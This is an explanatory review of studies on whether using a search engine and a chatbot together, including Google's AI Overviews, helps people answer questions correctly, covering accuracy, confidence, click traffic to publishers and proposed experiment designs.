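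Checking a chatbot's answer against facts the reader already knows is misleading, because those facts tend to be widely known, and language models get such facts right most often. A correct date for a famous battle is weak evidence that the same answer is right about an obscure general.

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) studied 22 people who thought aloud while using a nearly identical page, again with GPT-3.5. Each person answered four yes-or-no health questions, first from what they already knew and then after using the page. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials.

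| Question | Right before | Right after | Confidence before (1 to 7) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? (yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (no) | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (no) | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |

On the last two questions, people with both tools did worse than before they looked anything up, and became much more confident. The treatment in each question doesn't work, and both tools may have returned more material in favour of it than against it, though the study didn't test this.

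Eight people switched from search to the chatbot, 12 times in all, because the search results had not answered the question. People seldom left the chatbot for that reason, because it always gave an answer, but some went back to search to check that answer. Using at least one checking method, such as judging a source or comparing several, was barely correlated with getting the right answer (0.03). Only one person who used only the chatbot checked an answer, by asking it which studies supported its claim about antioxidants, and that person then got the question right.

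### When people choose how many tools to use

Participants in the think-aloud study could use either tool or both. They did much worse when they used both, but they also used both more often on hard questions, in 66% of attempts at the two hard questions and 36% of attempts at the two easy ones. The last column of this table shows what each group would have scored if only the mix of questions had affected the results.

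| Tools used | Answers | Right | Expected from the mix of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 26 | 77% | 67% |
| Chatbot only | 17 | 76% | 82% |
| Both | 45 | 47% | 50% |

The mix of questions accounts for the whole gap between using both tools and using only the chatbot, and for more than half of the gap between using both and using only search. The rest of the search gap could be due to chance, or to people opening the second tool only when the first leaves them confused.

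Two studies of students in Bangladesh found the opposite result and share the same flaw. Sayeedi and colleagues watched 12 students work through academic tasks. Those who used only GPT scored 83%, those who used only Google scored 78%, and those who used both scored 90%. Using both would therefore add seven points over GPT alone and take 11 minutes longer. But eight of the 12 students were in a fourth group that picked tools freely at each step. That leaves four students for the other three groups, so at least two of those three scores must come from one student each.

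Rahman and colleagues report a smaller gain on English test questions, with 88% for LLMs alone, 80% for search alone and 90% for both. The students who used both also took 11 minutes longer than those who used only LLMs. In both papers, students who used both tools scored 90% and those who picked freely scored between 82% and 88%, so the second paper again adds little to the first. Both papers group students by their own habits, and students who use two tools may be more careful in general.

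### Shopping for a car with one tool or both

In *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, Selker and Wu (2024) had five Americans who were thinking of buying a car research one with Google, then with ChatGPT 3.5, then with both. On average, they took 17.6 minutes with Google, 13.8 with ChatGPT and 14.4 with both, so using both was no faster than using ChatGPT alone. Individual times varied widely. One person needed 38 minutes with Google and 10 with both, while another needed 12 with Google and 29 with both.

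One participant in Selker and Wu's study said, "ChatGPT needs Google, but Google doesn't need ChatGPT." Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and each task described a different kind of buyer, so practice or the tasks themselves could explain any difference in time. Selker and Wu also had no way to judge whether people chose a good car.

Selker and Wu also typed hundreds of trial questions into both tools. They concluded that search is better for very specific, little-known information and ChatGPT is better at bringing together broad, well-known topics. For example, when they asked how to replace a fender well in a 2010 Prius, ChatGPT gave generic steps and listed tools that didn't suit the job. Their conclusion fits the accuracy tests, although the best models now answer many more obscure questions correctly than ChatGPT did in 2023. Selker and Wu judged the answers themselves, and not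 always on accuracy. They rated ChatGPT better for fact-checkers because it was "more direct and focused", although wrong answers can also be direct and focused.

### AI Overviews and clicks

Google's AI Overviews, which put a generated answer and a list of links on one page, are the most widely used combination of the two tools. Researchers know much more about how the overviews affect clicking than about whether they help people find the right answer.

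In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at Pew (2026) analysed 68,879 different searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

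These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for query length, query wording and each person's habits. But Overviews appear for particular kinds of query, and people may click on fewer results for those anyway. Pew also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some searches may be in the wrong group. Google has called the method flawed and the set of queries skewed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

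A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser and followed them for two weeks in January and February 2026. Everyone installed a browser extension, which removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the space for 374 people, and changed nothing for 396. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

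The table covers the searches for which Google produced an Overview, about 41% of the total. The figures come from the June 2026 revision of the paper, as PPC Land reports them.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 73% | 54% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 40%. The two groups behaved alike on searches without an Overview, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. It was large for informational queries but too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero for navigational and transactional ones, as Broder's categories would predict.

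The experiment detected no effect of Overviews on how often people searched. People who saw them averaged 98 searches in two weeks, about 5 more than those who did not, with a margin of error on that difference of about 17 either way.

The effect on individual websites depends on what they offer. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. An earlier version of the study reported a 15% fall. Only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, where Overviews became standard in May 2024, so the effect on people who saw them was probably larger.

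Reddit gained activity instead. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) compared Reddit's sexually explicit communities, which Google doesn't let Overviews cite, with its other communities. After Overviews expanded to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the explicit ones. The rise was more than twice as large in communities based on opinions and personal experience as in factual ones. A summary can answer a factual question, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still want to read the discussion. Most of the extra gain in the opinion and experience communities disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions.

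### Are people better off with the summaries?

Fewer clicks can mean that people gave up or that they found their answer on the results page, which search companies call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking model in which clicks rose but predicted good abandonment fell. In another test, the opposite happened. Clicks alone therefore can't show whether a change to a search page has helped people.

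Agarwal and Sen also asked people about their experience at the end of the two weeks. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw Overviews and people who didn't gave the same average ratings for satisfaction with Google (4.0), quality of information (4.1) and ease of finding it (4.0). The researchers conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. But the ratings cover everything people searched for over two weeks, so they could miss a few seconds saved on some searches.

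The experiment sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. Their ratings were about a point lower on each question, and many dropped out or found ways around the extension. Those who stayed were probably the least dissatisfied, so the true ratings may be even lower. This group had to use a chatbot even to reach a particular website, so the result shows that people dislike having only AI search, but not how they would rate it for questions that suit it.

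Neither the Pew study nor the experiment measured whether people got correct answers. Agarwal and Sen's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling, time and survey answers as outcomes, but not correctness. Satisfaction is a poor measure of correctness, since the car buyers whom GPT-3.5 misled rated it as reliable as the other group rated the search engine.

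*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) did measure correctness. It compared a page of ten links, a page with an AI Overview and a copilot designed to support people's own judgement, on health topics that included melatonin, antioxidants and traction. People with the Overview had significantly lower odds of answering correctly than people with only the links, while the copilot made no significant difference. People were about equally confident with all three. Since the Overview group did worse than the links group, the Overview showed no gain from combining search and a chatbot, whatever people would have scored with a chatbot alone. But the result comes from a few health questions, and people in the think-aloud study also did badly on two of them.

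In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people rated the accuracy of LLM-generated text with or without web search results. When the text was accurate, those with search results were more confident in their ratings. That extra confidence is useful only if they are also better at spotting inaccurate text.

### Experiments that could show a gain

The simplest suitable experiment would randomly assign people to a search engine, a chatbot or both, give everyone the same questions, and mark the answers. The combination would have helped if the group with both tools scored higher than the better of the other two groups. Researchers could also have each person use every tool in turn, if they rotated the tasks. *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of rotation. Its 40 pairs of students each used Google and three LLM agents in turn, and ten pairs did each combination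 of task and tool. However, the pairs couldn't use Google alongside an agent.

A fourth group would make the result easier to interpret. People with both tools might do better because they pick the right one for each question, without combining them. If the fourth group could choose either tool for each question but not use both, any advantage over this group for people who could use both on the same question would come from combining them.

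The table shows which parts of the basic design each study had. For the two studies of AI Overviews, "both" means a page with an Overview and links.

| Study | Search alone | Chatbot alone | Both | Researchers assigned the tools | Marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sayeedi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
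| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selker and Wu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a fixed order | No |
| Agarwal and Sen | Yes | Yes, AI Mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Can You Tell Me?* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the seven has all five parts, and most are far too small. If the better single tool gave people the right answer 80% of the time and the pair raised that to 85%, an experiment would need about 900 people per group, each answering one question, for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Agarwal and Sen's experiment came closest to that size, and their extension already controls what people see during their own searches. It didn't measure correctness, but they could add that by asking participants what they had concluded after a sample of those searches and checking the answers.
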